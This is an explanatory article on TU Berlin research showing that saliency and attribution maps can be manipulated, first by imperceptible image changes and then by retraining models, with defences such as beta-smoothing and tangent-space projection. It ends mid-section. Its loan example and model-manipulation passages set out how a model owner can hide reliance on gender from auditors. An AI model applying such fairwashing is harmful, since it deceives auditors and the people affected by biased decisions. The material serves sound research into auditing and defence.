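# Manipulable Explanations: The TU Berlin Research on Fairwashing and What It Means for Audits

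## What explanation maps are and why their reliability was questioned

An explanation method scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to a trained neural network's answer. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) showed that someone can replace an explanation almost at will with a very different, false one of their choosing, while the answer stays the same. They did this first by changing an image too slightly for a viewer to notice, and then by changing the network itself.

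### From class scores to explanation maps

The networks in question are classifiers, functions that take a list of numbers, the input features, and return one score for each class. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, turns them into 1,000 scores, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A final step usually converts the scores into probabilities, but by convention explanation methods use the unconverted scores.

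An explanation map gives each feature of a model's input a score for how much it mattered to the prediction. For an image, colouring each pixel by its score produces a heatmap. Researchers also call an explanation map an attribution or a saliency map. It is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that it is computed for a finished model. The alternative is to use a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of if-then rules.

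"How much it mattered" has no single mathematical definition, so each method uses its own. Both TU Berlin papers test four methods, three of which have short formulas. In these formulas, x is the input, xᵢ is one of its features, g(x) is the score of the predicted class, and hᵢ(x) is the score the method gives that feature.

- Gradient: hᵢ(x) = ∂g(x)/∂xᵢ. This is the rate at which the class score changes when the feature changes slightly and all others stay put.
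- Gradient times input: hᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂g(x)/∂xᵢ. For a linear model, this is exactly what the feature contributes to the class score.
- Integrated gradients: hᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂g(x̄ + t(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dt. The baseline x̄ is an input that stands for "nothing there", often a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by how far the feature has moved. The feature scores add up to g(x) − g(x̄).

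The fourth method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It passes the output score back through the network, one layer at a time, to the pixels. It divides each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, so the total stays the same at every layer. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints, and several rules for dividing the shares satisfy them. The two manipulation papers use a rule that counts only positive weights, with a separate rule for the first layer. The 2019 paper also tests guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, and pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data.

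Accepted explanation methods can differ widely even on a simple score. For 2a + 0.5b at a = 1 and b = 4, the score is 4. The gradient is (2, 0.5), which makes a appear four times as important as b. Gradient times input gives (2, 2), which makes them equally important. Integrated gradients also gives (2, 2) with a baseline of zero, but with the baseline a = 1, b = 0 it gives (0, 2), which assigns all the importance to b. These results are all correct, because the gradient measures sensitivity to a small change, while the other two methods divide up a total, which for integrated gradients depends on the baseline.

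Explanation methods disagree substantially on real models. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order. There is also no correct map to compare the explanations with. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, that producing one would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which is what the map is supposed to show. A viewer who sees a strange heatmap therefore cannot easily tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault.

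### What people hoped explanations would do

Bach and colleagues wanted to give heatmaps to human experts, who could then check a classification and look more closely at the regions it depended on. In the usual example, from medicine, a doctor told that a tissue image shows a malignant tumour would want to see which part of the image led to that result, and might take a biopsy there. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that explains why it refused a loan. The bank could use the explanation to show that the refusal did not depend on illegal or unethical grounds, and to tell the customer what to improve.

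Both hopes depend on people reading explanations critically, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research in which people trusted predictions more readily when an explanation came with them, often without examining it carefully.

Unlike the doctor, the bank has an interest in what the explanation shows. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named the resulting danger in *Fairwashing*, a word they use for giving people the false impression that a model meets certain ethical standards. Their scenario has a company that fears an audit of an unfair model. It leaves the model unchanged, searches for a simple rule list that imitates most of the model's decisions while scoring better on a fairness measure, and shows the auditor that list. Anders and colleagues adopted the word for a different technique, in which the bank correctly computes the explanation with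 a standard method and the deception lies in the model.

### The Berlin group

Both papers came from TU Berlin's Machine Learning Group, which already had experience in explanation research. Klaus-Robert Müller headed the group, and one co-author of the 2019 paper was at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI). Müller had co-written *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), which proposed gradients of the class probability as "local explanation vectors", an early form of the gradient explanation. He also co-wrote the LRP paper, and Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains* credits the method to a team he led with Wojciech Samek.

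The group also wrote much of the software that implements these methods. Maximilian Alber, second author of the 2019 manipulation paper, was first author of the paper on the iNNvestigate library, which lets a user run about a dozen methods on the same network. In that paper, *iNNvestigate neural networks!* (2018), Alber and colleagues deliberately wrote of "analyzing" networks rather than "explaining" or "interpreting" them, and left the interpretation to the user. The group kept building such tools after finding a serious weakness in them. Christopher Anders, an author of both manipulation papers, went on to lead work on Zennit, a toolkit for LRP and related methods that Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021) describe in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*.

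### Doubts before 2019

Three earlier papers had already given reasons for caution. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched for small changes to an image that would alter the explanation map as much as possible, while limiting the change to each pixel and keeping the predicted label the same. They tested gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (a relative of LRP) on 512 ImageNet photographs. Some attacks lowered the scores of the most important pixels or moved the map's centre of mass. Another shifted importance to a chosen region, so that the map for a photograph of a truck highlighted a cloud above it. Even when random noise moved each pixel value up or down by 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average.

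Ghorbani and colleagues attributed the fragility to the network rather than to the explanation methods. A gradient map shows how sensitive the network is at one exact input, and it does so correctly both before and after the change. The maps differ because the sensitivities themselves differ. This is correct, but it is little help to a doctor who wants to know about the tumour rather than the network's sensitivity at one precise setting of 150,528 numbers.

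In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker, Alber and colleagues reported a different problem. They added a constant m to every input and changed the bias in the network's first layer from b to b − wᵀm, where w stands for the weights. The two changes cancel, since wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b, so every later computation stays the same. On handwritten digits, both versions of the network were 98.3% accurate. Their gradient maps also matched, but gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero each gave different maps for the two versions.

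The earlier example shows why. If b is recorded as its difference from 4, so that c = b − 4, the score becomes 2a + 0.5c + 2. The model is the same, but at the same input c is 0, and gradient times input changes from (2, 2) to (2, 0). Kindermans and colleagues then selected the constant shift so that a picture of their choice, such as a hand-drawn cat, would appear in the explanation.

In the third paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which removed any real relationship between the images and labels. Gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps barely changed when the weights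 were randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still looked plausible after many layers had been randomised, although the signs of their scores were scrambled by then.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later weakened the case against guided backpropagation. Its experiments show that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed the test on images built to contain several objects. These results don't undermine the warning against judging maps by eye.

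The plain gradient did well in two of these three papers. It was unaffected by the constant shift, and it responded to the weights as it should. Neither property protects it against deliberate manipulation, and the second even helps a manipulator. Because the map depends on the weights, whoever controls the weights has a way to control the map.

### Changing the input and changing the model

Input manipulation changes the explanation by slightly changing the input while leaving the model alone. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. They distinguish their work from that of Ghorbani and colleagues because they aim to reproduce an entire target map, the false explanation that the manipulator has chosen in advance. Moving importance towards a cloud only loosely approaches this aim. The manipulator must be able to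 alter the image before it reaches the classifier, as the sender or anyone else who handles the file can. The 2019 method also requires the network itself, or a close copy, to compute derivatives through it. The classifier's owner may not know about the manipulation.

Model manipulation alters a model so that its explanations change while its outputs on real data stay almost the same. Anders and colleagues did this in 2020, building on work by Heo and colleagues, who had trained networks to produce misleading maps with only a small loss of accuracy. Only someone who trains the model or can replace it can do this, which in the loan example means the bank or its software supplier. They don't need to alter any customer's data, and retraining the model once affects the explanations for all customers.

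### Tangent and normal directions

Both papers explain their results with geometry, most of which can be illustrated with a hiking map. Someone who walks along a contour line, in the tangent direction, stays at the same height. The steepest way up is at a right angle to the contour, in the normal direction. If height represents the class score, the gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so the gradient explanation is normal to the surface on which the score is constant.

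In the linear example, the inputs with a score of 4 form the straight line 2a + 0.5b = 4. A step of (1, −4) stays on the line, and the gradient (2, 0.5) is perpendicular to it, since 2 · 1 + 0.5 · (−4) = 0. This model's contours are all straight and parallel, and its gradient is the same for every input. A neural network's contours bend, and curvature measures how quickly the gradient's direction turns as one moves along them. Input manipulation exploits places where the curvature is high, because a short step along the contour there turns the gradient sharply without changing the score.

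The 2020 paper concerns another surface, the data manifold. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and real photographs occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images, somewhat like a sheet of paper in a large room. Tangent directions run along the sheet from one realistic image to another, while normal directions lead off it. The constant-score surface has one normal direction and many tangent ones, whereas the data manifold has comparatively few tangent directions and many normal ones. Training examples lie on the sheet, so they determine how the score changes along it but not how it changes away from it.

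### Measuring whether two maps match

Dombrowski and colleagues use three measures to judge how close a manipulated map comes to its target. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch for brightness, contrast and pattern, and identical images score 1. The Pearson correlation coefficient measures whether the scores in two maps rise and fall together, and 1 is again a perfect match. The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between corresponding scores, so 0 is a perfect match. A low mean squared error can be misleading, however, because the group scales every map so that its scores add up to one. The average pixel in a 224 by 224 map then scores about 0.00002, so even two maps with little in common can have a tiny error.

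## The 2019 paper: changing the explanation by changing the image

The 2019 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues opens with a photograph and an almost identical copy of it. The network gives both the same output, but the explanation map for the copy spells out "this explanation was manipulated".

### The conditions and the objective

In what follows, x is the original image, x′ the altered one, and hᵗ the target map. The altered image has to meet three conditions:

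- The network's output stays nearly the same, so g(x′) ≈ g(x). Here g means the output for every class, not just the winning one.
- The explanation is close to the target, so h(x′) ≈ hᵗ.
- The change to the image, ‖x′ − x‖, is so small that a viewer can hardly see it.

The condition on the output is stricter than that of Ghorbani and colleagues, who required only that the predicted label stay the same.

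To find such an image, Dombrowski and colleagues minimise a sum of two terms:

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

The first term is large when the explanation is far from the target, and the second is large when the network's output has changed. The number γ sets the balance between them. The search uses gradient descent, as network training does, but adjusts the pixels instead of the network's weights. No term penalizes the size of the change to the image. The search starts at the original image, and the group measured afterwards how far the final image had moved from it.

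For gradient explanations, the search needs the derivative of the map with respect to each pixel, and since the map is already a derivative, this is a second derivative. The networks in the experiments use relu units, where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The slope of relu is 0 on one side of the corner and 1 on the other, so its second derivative is zero on both sides and doesn't show how to change the pixels. The group therefore ran the search on a copy of the network that replaced relu with a smooth function, softplus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz)), which follows relu closely when β is large and rounds off the corner when β is small. They then tested the finished image on the original relu network, so the results apply to the real classifier.

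The method works only if the explanation is differentiable. A reviewer pointed out this limitation in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper.

### The experiment

The main experiment used VGG-16, a standard image classifier already trained on ImageNet. For each of six explanation methods, the group altered 100 randomly selected images. They changed each image until its explanation map matched that of another random image. In the paper's illustration, a photograph of a dog ends up with the explanation of a photograph of a cat.

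For all six methods, the manipulated maps closely resembled their targets and the altered images closely resembled the originals, both on the three similarity measures and by eye. The predicted class never changed. The median change in the output, measured across all class probabilities together, was on the order of 0.001.

The checks on other networks and another dataset were narrower. The group obtained comparable results on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, but only for the gradient method. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they tested only LRP.

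According to the abstract, explanations can be manipulated "arbitrarily". The evidence is the range of targets the search reached, mostly maps of unrelated photographs, plus the written message. This is enough to make the explanation of a single image untrustworthy when someone else has handled the file, though it doesn't prove that every possible map can be produced.

### Why a small step can turn the gradient

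The gradient is perpendicular to the surface of constant output, so its direction can change greatly between two nearby images with almost the same output only where that surface curves sharply.

Theorem 1 of the paper makes this precise. Let n be the gradient divided by its own length, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged. For two nearby inputs p and q with the same score,

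‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

Here d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path from p to q along the surface, λ is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The theorem applies to networks with softplus units and requires the gradient's length to stay above some minimum near p.

The proof first bounds the network's second derivatives. Differentiating softplus twice produces a factor of β, so they are at most β times a quantity computed from the weights. The curvature of the surface equals the second derivatives along it divided by the length of the gradient, so the gradient must not become too short. Together, these bounds limit how fast the normal direction turns per unit of distance. Adding up the turning along the shortest path gives the inequality.

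A small example, not from the paper, shows the effect. Let g = relu(a) + relu(b). The inputs (1, −0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) both have a score of 1. At the first input b is negative, so only a contributes and the gradient is (1, 0). At the second input both contribute and the gradient is (1, 1). A step of about 0.02 turns the gradient by 45 degrees, and b goes from having no importance to having as much as a.

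With softplus at β = 1 in place of relu, the gradients at the same two inputs are about (0.731, 0.498) and (0.729, 0.502), so the same step turns the gradient by only about 0.3 degrees. The step also changes the score by about 0.003, so the two inputs are no longer on exactly the same contour. The turn is about 2 degrees at β = 10 and about 21 degrees at β = 100.

Relu corresponds to an infinitely large β, where the theorem sets no limit. The contours of a relu network are flat pieces that meet at kinks. As Sarpong and Commey put it, the prediction is piecewise linear but the attribution is piecewise constant, so the attribution jumps when the input crosses from one piece to the next.

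The theorem limits how far an explanation can move, but does not show that a manipulator can reach a given target. In the example above, the gradient is always (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), so no alteration will produce the map (1, −1), however sharp the kinks are. VGG-16 has far more pieces, and only the experiment shows how much freedom they give a manipulator. The theorem also covers only the gradient method. Dombrowski and colleagues left an extension to LRP and similar methods for future work, though they expected one to hold because their experiments on those methods gave similar results. In their conclusion, they call high curvature "one important culprit", which is more cautious than the paper's title.

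### Smoothing the explanation

Since the limit in Theorem 1 is proportional to β, a smaller β reduces how much a manipulator can change the explanation. The group's defence, β-smoothing, keeps the relu network for predictions but computes the explanation on a copy with softplus units and a β of around 1. When they applied it to images they had already manipulated, the original explanation reappeared as β fell, for every explanation method they considered.

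An older technique, SmoothGrad, has a similar effect to β-smoothing. It averages the maps from several copies of the image, each with random noise added. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent for a network with a single layer, relu(wᵀx). Averaging its gradient over noise with a particular bell-shaped distribution gives exactly the gradient of a softplus network. The proof does not extend to deeper networks, where they observed only that the two kinds of map look alike. β-smoothing takes less computation because it needs one forward and backward pass through the network, while SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50.

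Undoing an old manipulation is an easy test, because the manipulator didn't know about the defence. A manipulator who does know can put the smoothed map into the objective and search again. The group tried this with 100 targeted attacks on the plain, β-smoothed and SmoothGrad versions of the gradient and LRP maps. The smoothed maps ended up further from their targets than the plain ones, and the changes to the images were as large or larger. β-smoothing and SmoothGrad did about equally well, making manipulation harder without ruling it out.

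One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked whether a β-smoothed map still explains the original network, since it comes from a different one. In the two-variable example, b has no importance in the relu network at (1, −0.01) and the same importance as a at (0.99, 0.01). In the softplus version, b has about two thirds of a's importance at both points, which matches the relu network at neither. The smoothed map can be defended as a description of the neighbourhood, where b matters on one side of zero and not on the other. That may well be more useful, but it doesn't describe how the relu network behaves at the point itself.

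### Training networks to have steadier explanations

The same reviewer asked what would happen if a network had softplus units from the start of training, so that the same network made the predictions and was explained. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) tested this and two other changes to training in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. They also described why someone might manipulate an input in the credit example. A customer could alter the input so that a decision appears to rest on a forbidden feature, and then contest the decision.

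Their theory uses the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the score, which records how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each input feature changes. If the size of the Hessian never exceeds H*, then

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ H* · L

where h is the gradient explanation and L is the length of any path from x to x′. Unlike Theorem 1, this inequality does not require the two inputs to have exactly the same score. For fully connected networks, the group then showed that the size of the Hessian is limited by the sizes of the weights and by the first and second derivatives of the activation function. Each of their three remedies reduces one of these quantities:

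- Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights a little at every training step.
- Softplus units with a small β, whose second derivative is at most β/4.
- A penalty on the Hessian itself, added to the training objective. Computing the Hessian exactly would take one backward pass per input pixel, so they estimate its size from a random direction. A single sample was off by about 6%.

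A small β does not by itself protect explanations from manipulation. The paper's appendix shows that if you change a softplus network's β, you can rescale its weights and biases so that it still computes the same function and therefore gives the same explanations. In practice, training did not offset a smaller β by rescaling the weights. Networks trained with a smaller β had weights of about the same size and a smaller Hessian.

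The inequality helps in choosing remedies but is far too loose to serve as a guarantee. One of the group's networks, with weight decay and β = 10, had an average weight norm of about 11 and an estimated Hessian norm of about 92. For a fully connected network with six layers of that norm, the formula gives a limit of more than a trillion.

The experiments used a small network on CIFAR-10. The group added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range to all 10,000 test images and measured the correlation between the explanations before and after.

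| Explanation method | Ordinary network | Network with all three remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

For the gradient method, weight decay alone raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.45. Adding softplus units raised it to 0.49, and adding the Hessian penalty raised it to 0.73. Accuracy also rose, from 85.8% for the ordinary network to 88.2% with all three remedies, mainly because weight decay improves accuracy. A much stronger Hessian penalty raised the correlation to 0.90 but reduced accuracy to 82.7%.

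These tests measure robustness to random noise, but the paper's stated aim was protection against attacks. The appendix adds two other kinds of random noise, with smaller gains from softplus and the Hessian penalty for one of them, but no test in which someone searches for an image that produces a chosen map. That omission matters because LRP was the steadiest method under noise, with a correlation of 0.91 even in the ordinary network, yet in 2019 the same group had steered LRP maps to their targets on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The networks were different, so the comparison is not exact, but a high score in this table is still weak evidence that a method or network would withstand deliberate manipulation.

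### Later defences

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) tested trained defences in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* by searching for the small input change that turns the explanation map furthest while hardly affecting the output. Their measure runs from 0, for a map that keeps its direction, to 2, for one that reverses. On ResNet-50, trained on ten ImageNet classes, ordinary training gave a sensitivity of 0.61 for gradient-based maps, a turn of roughly 35 degrees. An explicit curvature penalty reduced it to 0.11 but made training about four times slower. Training with a high learning rate reduced it to 0.10 with almost no extra computation. They argue that large training steps keep the network out of sharply curved regions of its weight space, and that low curvature there tends to go with low curvature in the input. They prove this link only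 on average and under idealised assumptions.

Replacing relu with softplus after training gave the best sensitivity of all, 0.00, but the network's accuracy fell to 10%, or chance level for ten classes. This does not test β-smoothing directly, because β-smoothing would still take its predictions from the relu network. But the result makes the reviewer's question harder to dismiss, because a copy that can no longer classify images is a poor guide to the original network.

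Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that these gains often failed to carry over to attention maps, a common way to explain transformer networks by showing how strongly the network draws on each part of the image. Their search took only 10 steps for gradient-based maps, while the 2019 manipulations took hundreds or thousands, so a manipulator who ran more steps might do better.

Adversarial training teaches a network using images altered to mislead it. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that this usually makes maps steadier when the input changes, but can make them less steady under changes that preserve the prediction, which are the kind used to manipulate explanations. To fix this, the paper proposes an extra smoothing step inside the network. Another approach is to combine several explanation methods. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial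 intelligence* (2023) reports that such combinations resist input manipulation better, because the attacker had targeted only one of the methods. An attacker who knew the combination could target all of them at once.

Only a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that covers every change to the image up to a given size, avoids guessing how good the manipulator is. Earlier certificates gave one number for a whole image. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) produced the first certificates for individual pixels. Their procedure computes an explanation map for each of 100 noisy copies of the image and sorts the pixels in each map into two categories, the top K% and the rest. A pixel that falls in the same category often enough receives a certificate, and the procedure abstains on the others. It works with any explanation method because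 it needs only the finished maps.

The guarantee holds only for small changes, by default those with a total length (the square root of the summed squares) of up to 0.10. For pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of that size spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph would move each value by less than a tenth of one brightness step. The noisy copies used to compute the certificate are much further from the original, at a distance of about 58. LRP could be steady under noise and still open to manipulation partly because random noise spreads over all 150,528 directions, while a manipulator can put the whole change into the few that affect the explanation most.

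Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods at the level of input pixels. The methods that received the most certificates were LRP and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the score changes. The gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation received almost none. The certificates apply to the smoothed two-category map, not to the scores in the original map.

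All these defences aim to keep the explanation the same when the image barely changes. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that a stable explanation does not guarantee that the model uses the right features. A network that relies on a hospital's watermark to detect tumours could still have a stable explanation.

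## The 2020 paper: changing the model while keeping its answers

Altering an image falsifies one explanation, whereas altering the model can falsify all of them.

### Training a model to mislead

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, trained existing ImageNet networks a little further. They penalized wrong answers, as usual, but also explanations that differed from the ones they wanted. Some runs moved importance to the frame of the image, or away from the pixels that had scored highest. Others swapped the explanations of two classes, so that the map for "African elephant" highlighted a fire truck in the same picture. They targeted LRP and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from one of the network's last layers.

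This lowered top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's top prediction is correct, by about 2 percentage points. The largest drop among the 24 altered networks was from 76.1% to 73.0%. The altered networks also produced false explanations for images outside the training set, and often under explanation methods that Heo and colleagues had not targeted. But success depended on the network. Swapping the two classes' LRP maps worked on about 95% of test images for VGG19 and on none for DenseNet121.

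The paper's motivating example was a model that predicts income. LRP showed that it relied heavily on race and sex. A "lazy developer" who wants to pass an inspection could retrain the model until those two features disappear from the explanation. The model would still be biased, and its accuracy would be essentially the same.

Anders and colleagues made the stronger claim that any classifier can be replaced by another that gives exactly the same outputs on all realistic data, but whose explanations follow almost any chosen target. This works because training fixes the classifier's score only along the data manifold, and most directions are perpendicular to it. A gradient explanation has components in both kinds of direction, so the data don't determine most of it.

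### The loan example

The paper's simplest case is a bank that decides on loans with logistic regression, a weighted sum of features converted into a probability. Anders and colleagues first tried two real credit datasets, but the licences did not allow them to publish the results, so they generated artificial applicants. Gender is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and they divided each income by the highest one, so that none exceeds 1. The score is

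0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income

Men therefore score between 0.9 and 1.0, and women between −0.9 and −0.8. If the bank lends whenever the score is positive, it accepts every man and refuses every woman. The gradient, (0.9, 0.1), makes the model's reliance on gender obvious.

To hide it, the bank adds a third feature, the tax each applicant paid. With a flat tax rate, taxes are always 0.4 times income, so 0.4 · income − taxes is zero for every applicant. The bank can add any multiple of this expression to the score without changing a single decision. In the paper the multiple is 1,000:

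0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income + 1000 · (0.4 · income − taxes)

The weights change from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000).

| Explanation | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gradient, altered model | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 |
| Gradient times input, altered model, man with income 1 | 0.9 | 400.1 | −400 |
| Gradient without its normal part, either model | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 |

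For a man with an income of 1, the two financial contributions are 400.1 and −400. They add up to 0.1, the amount income contributed before. But an explanation map shows them separately, so gender looks negligible next to them. Its share of the gradient, ignoring signs, falls from 90% to less than 0.1%.

The bank has not removed the 0.9 for gender, because it can only add multiples of (0, 0.4, −1), the direction normal to the plane on which all applicants lie, and the gender component of that direction is zero. The bank also cannot choose freely what the map will show, since income and taxes always appear together with opposite signs. Each further feature that depends linearly on the others would give the bank another direction it could add.

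The last row of the table shows how to undo the manipulation. The normal direction has a squared length of 0.4² + 1² = 1.16, and the original gradient overlaps with it by 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.04. Subtracting 0.04/1.16 times the normal direction from the original gradient leaves about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). For the altered model, the overlap is 1160.04, and subtracting 1160.04/1.16 times the normal direction leaves exactly the same map. This map divides the 0.1 between two features that carry the same information for these applicants, so it differs from the original explanation, in which taxes had no weight.

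### The general theorem

Theorem 2 of the paper extends the trick to curved data manifolds and arbitrary target maps. It assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface of d dimensions inside the D-dimensional space of possible inputs, with d much smaller than D. Then for any classifier g with bounded derivatives and any target map hᵗ, there is a classifier g̃ that agrees with g everywhere on the data manifold and whose gradient explanation h satisfies

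(1/D) · Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) − hᵢᵗ(x))² ≤ d/D

at every point x of the manifold. The left side is the mean squared error between the explanation and its target.

The proof builds the new classifier piece by piece:

1. Near a point on the manifold, choose coordinates so that the first d run along the manifold and the others measure how far an input lies off it.
2. Take the old score and add, for each normal direction, the distance off the manifold multiplied by the target's entry for that direction. On the manifold all these distances are zero, so the output is unchanged, but the slope in each normal direction now equals the target's entry.
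3. Blend the pieces into one smooth function, using weights that add up to 1 everywhere. Since all the pieces agree on the manifold, blending changes neither the outputs nor the slopes there.
4. Rescale the maps so that every entry lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The normal entries match the target exactly, and each of the d tangent entries is off by at most 1. Averaged over all D entries, the squared error is at most d/D.

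Because this guarantee averages over all features, on its own it ensures little resemblance to a target with few bright pixels. Anders and colleagues estimated that FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, has about 30 tangent dimensions out of 784, which gives a bound of 0.038. Suppose the target has 100 bright pixels at 0.5 and is zero elsewhere. A blank map differs from it by 100 · 0.25/784, or 0.032, and so satisfies the bound.

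The bound doesn't help in the loan example, because two of the three dimensions are tangent and d/D is therefore 2/3. The deception works there because the multiplier of 1,000 makes the normal part far larger than the rest.

The theorem also establishes only that a suitable function exists, not that a given network can represent it or that training will produce it. Anders and colleagues proved it for the gradient, gradient times input and one version of LRP. The evidence for integrated gradients and for the LRP rules they used in practice is experimental.

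### Altering real networks

The group took a trained neural network and trained it further to match the original's outputs while making the explanation of every training image resemble a picture of the number 42. They used a four-layer network for FashionMNIST and for the handwritten digits of MNIST, and VGG16 for CIFAR-10.

On test images that the altered networks had not seen in training, the maps showed a recognisable 42. Their structural similarity to the target was around 0.8. One altered network was enough to fool the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients together. Anders and colleagues summarise the side effects as an output error of around 0.001 and a change in accuracy of about 0.2 percent, but their detailed results differ by dataset:

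| Dataset | Original accuracy | Accuracy after alteration | Mean squared change in output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.97% | 98.84–98.96% | about 0.001 |
| FashionMNIST | 94.72% | 94.48–94.68% | below 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.47% | 91.53–92.08% | 0.006–0.009 |

So in practice the theorem's exact agreement holds only approximately, and least well on the most complex images. Even there, anyone who had never seen the original model would find it hard to notice a loss of less than one percentage point.

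Making every explanation map show a 42 proves that the maps can be controlled, but it would fool nobody. A manipulator would want maps that look plausible and differ from image to image. The training objective allows different targets for different groups of inputs, though the paper does not test this.

Sarpong and Commey point out that LIME and SHAP share the weakness. These two popular methods explain a decision by querying the model on altered versions of the input, but many of those versions are unrealistic, and a manipulator can make the model behave differently on them.

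### Removing the normal part

The paper's defence applies the last row of the loan table to any model. It removes the part of an explanation map that is perpendicular to the data manifold, which leaves a tangent-space-projected explanation. If two models agree everywhere on the manifold, their scores change at the same rate along it, so their projected gradients are identical.

The hard part is finding the tangent directions of real data, and the group used two methods. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, they took an image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a flat, 30-dimensional surface through them. This works only if the neighbours are slight variations of the image. In CIFAR-10, a photograph's nearest neighbours often show something else entirely, so the group trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it from that code. Changing the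 code slightly changes the rebuilt image into another realistic one, so the derivatives of the rebuilding step indicate the tangent directions. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for images of 32 by 32 pixels. The paper calls the task "expensive and challenging" for larger images such as ImageNet's.

After projection, the maps of the original and altered networks looked much alike. To check whether the projected maps still identified pixels that mattered, the group removed pixels from FashionMNIST images in order of importance and filled the gaps from the surrounding image. The projected maps did well on this test.

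They then attacked the defence directly by training networks to produce the 42 in the projected maps. These maps remained much further from the target than ordinary ones, even when the group more than doubled the weight on the explanation goal. The defence may have succeeded partly because of the choice of target. A projected map for a shirt can show only the ways in which shirts vary, which probably don't include a 42. An attacker would have a better chance with a target made of tangent directions, although according to the theory the attack must then change the model's behaviour on real data.

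The theory also assumes that the auditor's tangent directions are exactly right. If an auditor of the loan model estimates the tax rate as 0.41 instead of 0.4, projecting the altered gradient gives about (0.9, −8.5, −3.5), and the financial features dominate again. A smaller error is enough to cause this when the bank uses a larger multiplier.

Features with only a few possible values cause a different problem. The paper's example treats gender as a continuous quantity, but its value in the data is always 1 or −1, so the data don't determine how the score behaves in between. A bank could replace gender in the score with (3 · gender − gender³)/2. This is also 1 for men and −1 for women, so all decisions stay the same, but its slope is zero at both values. The gradient for gender is now zero for every applicant, and projection cannot restore it. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero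 would still reveal the 0.9, because they add up the slope between zero and the applicant's value.

### Is the tangent part more meaningful?

Projection protects an explanation only by discarding most of it, so it matters whether the remainder is the useful part. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) at the University of Tübingen studied this independently in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*. They divided the length of a map's tangent part by the length of the whole map, which gives 1 for a map that lies entirely in the tangent directions and 0 for one that is entirely normal to them.

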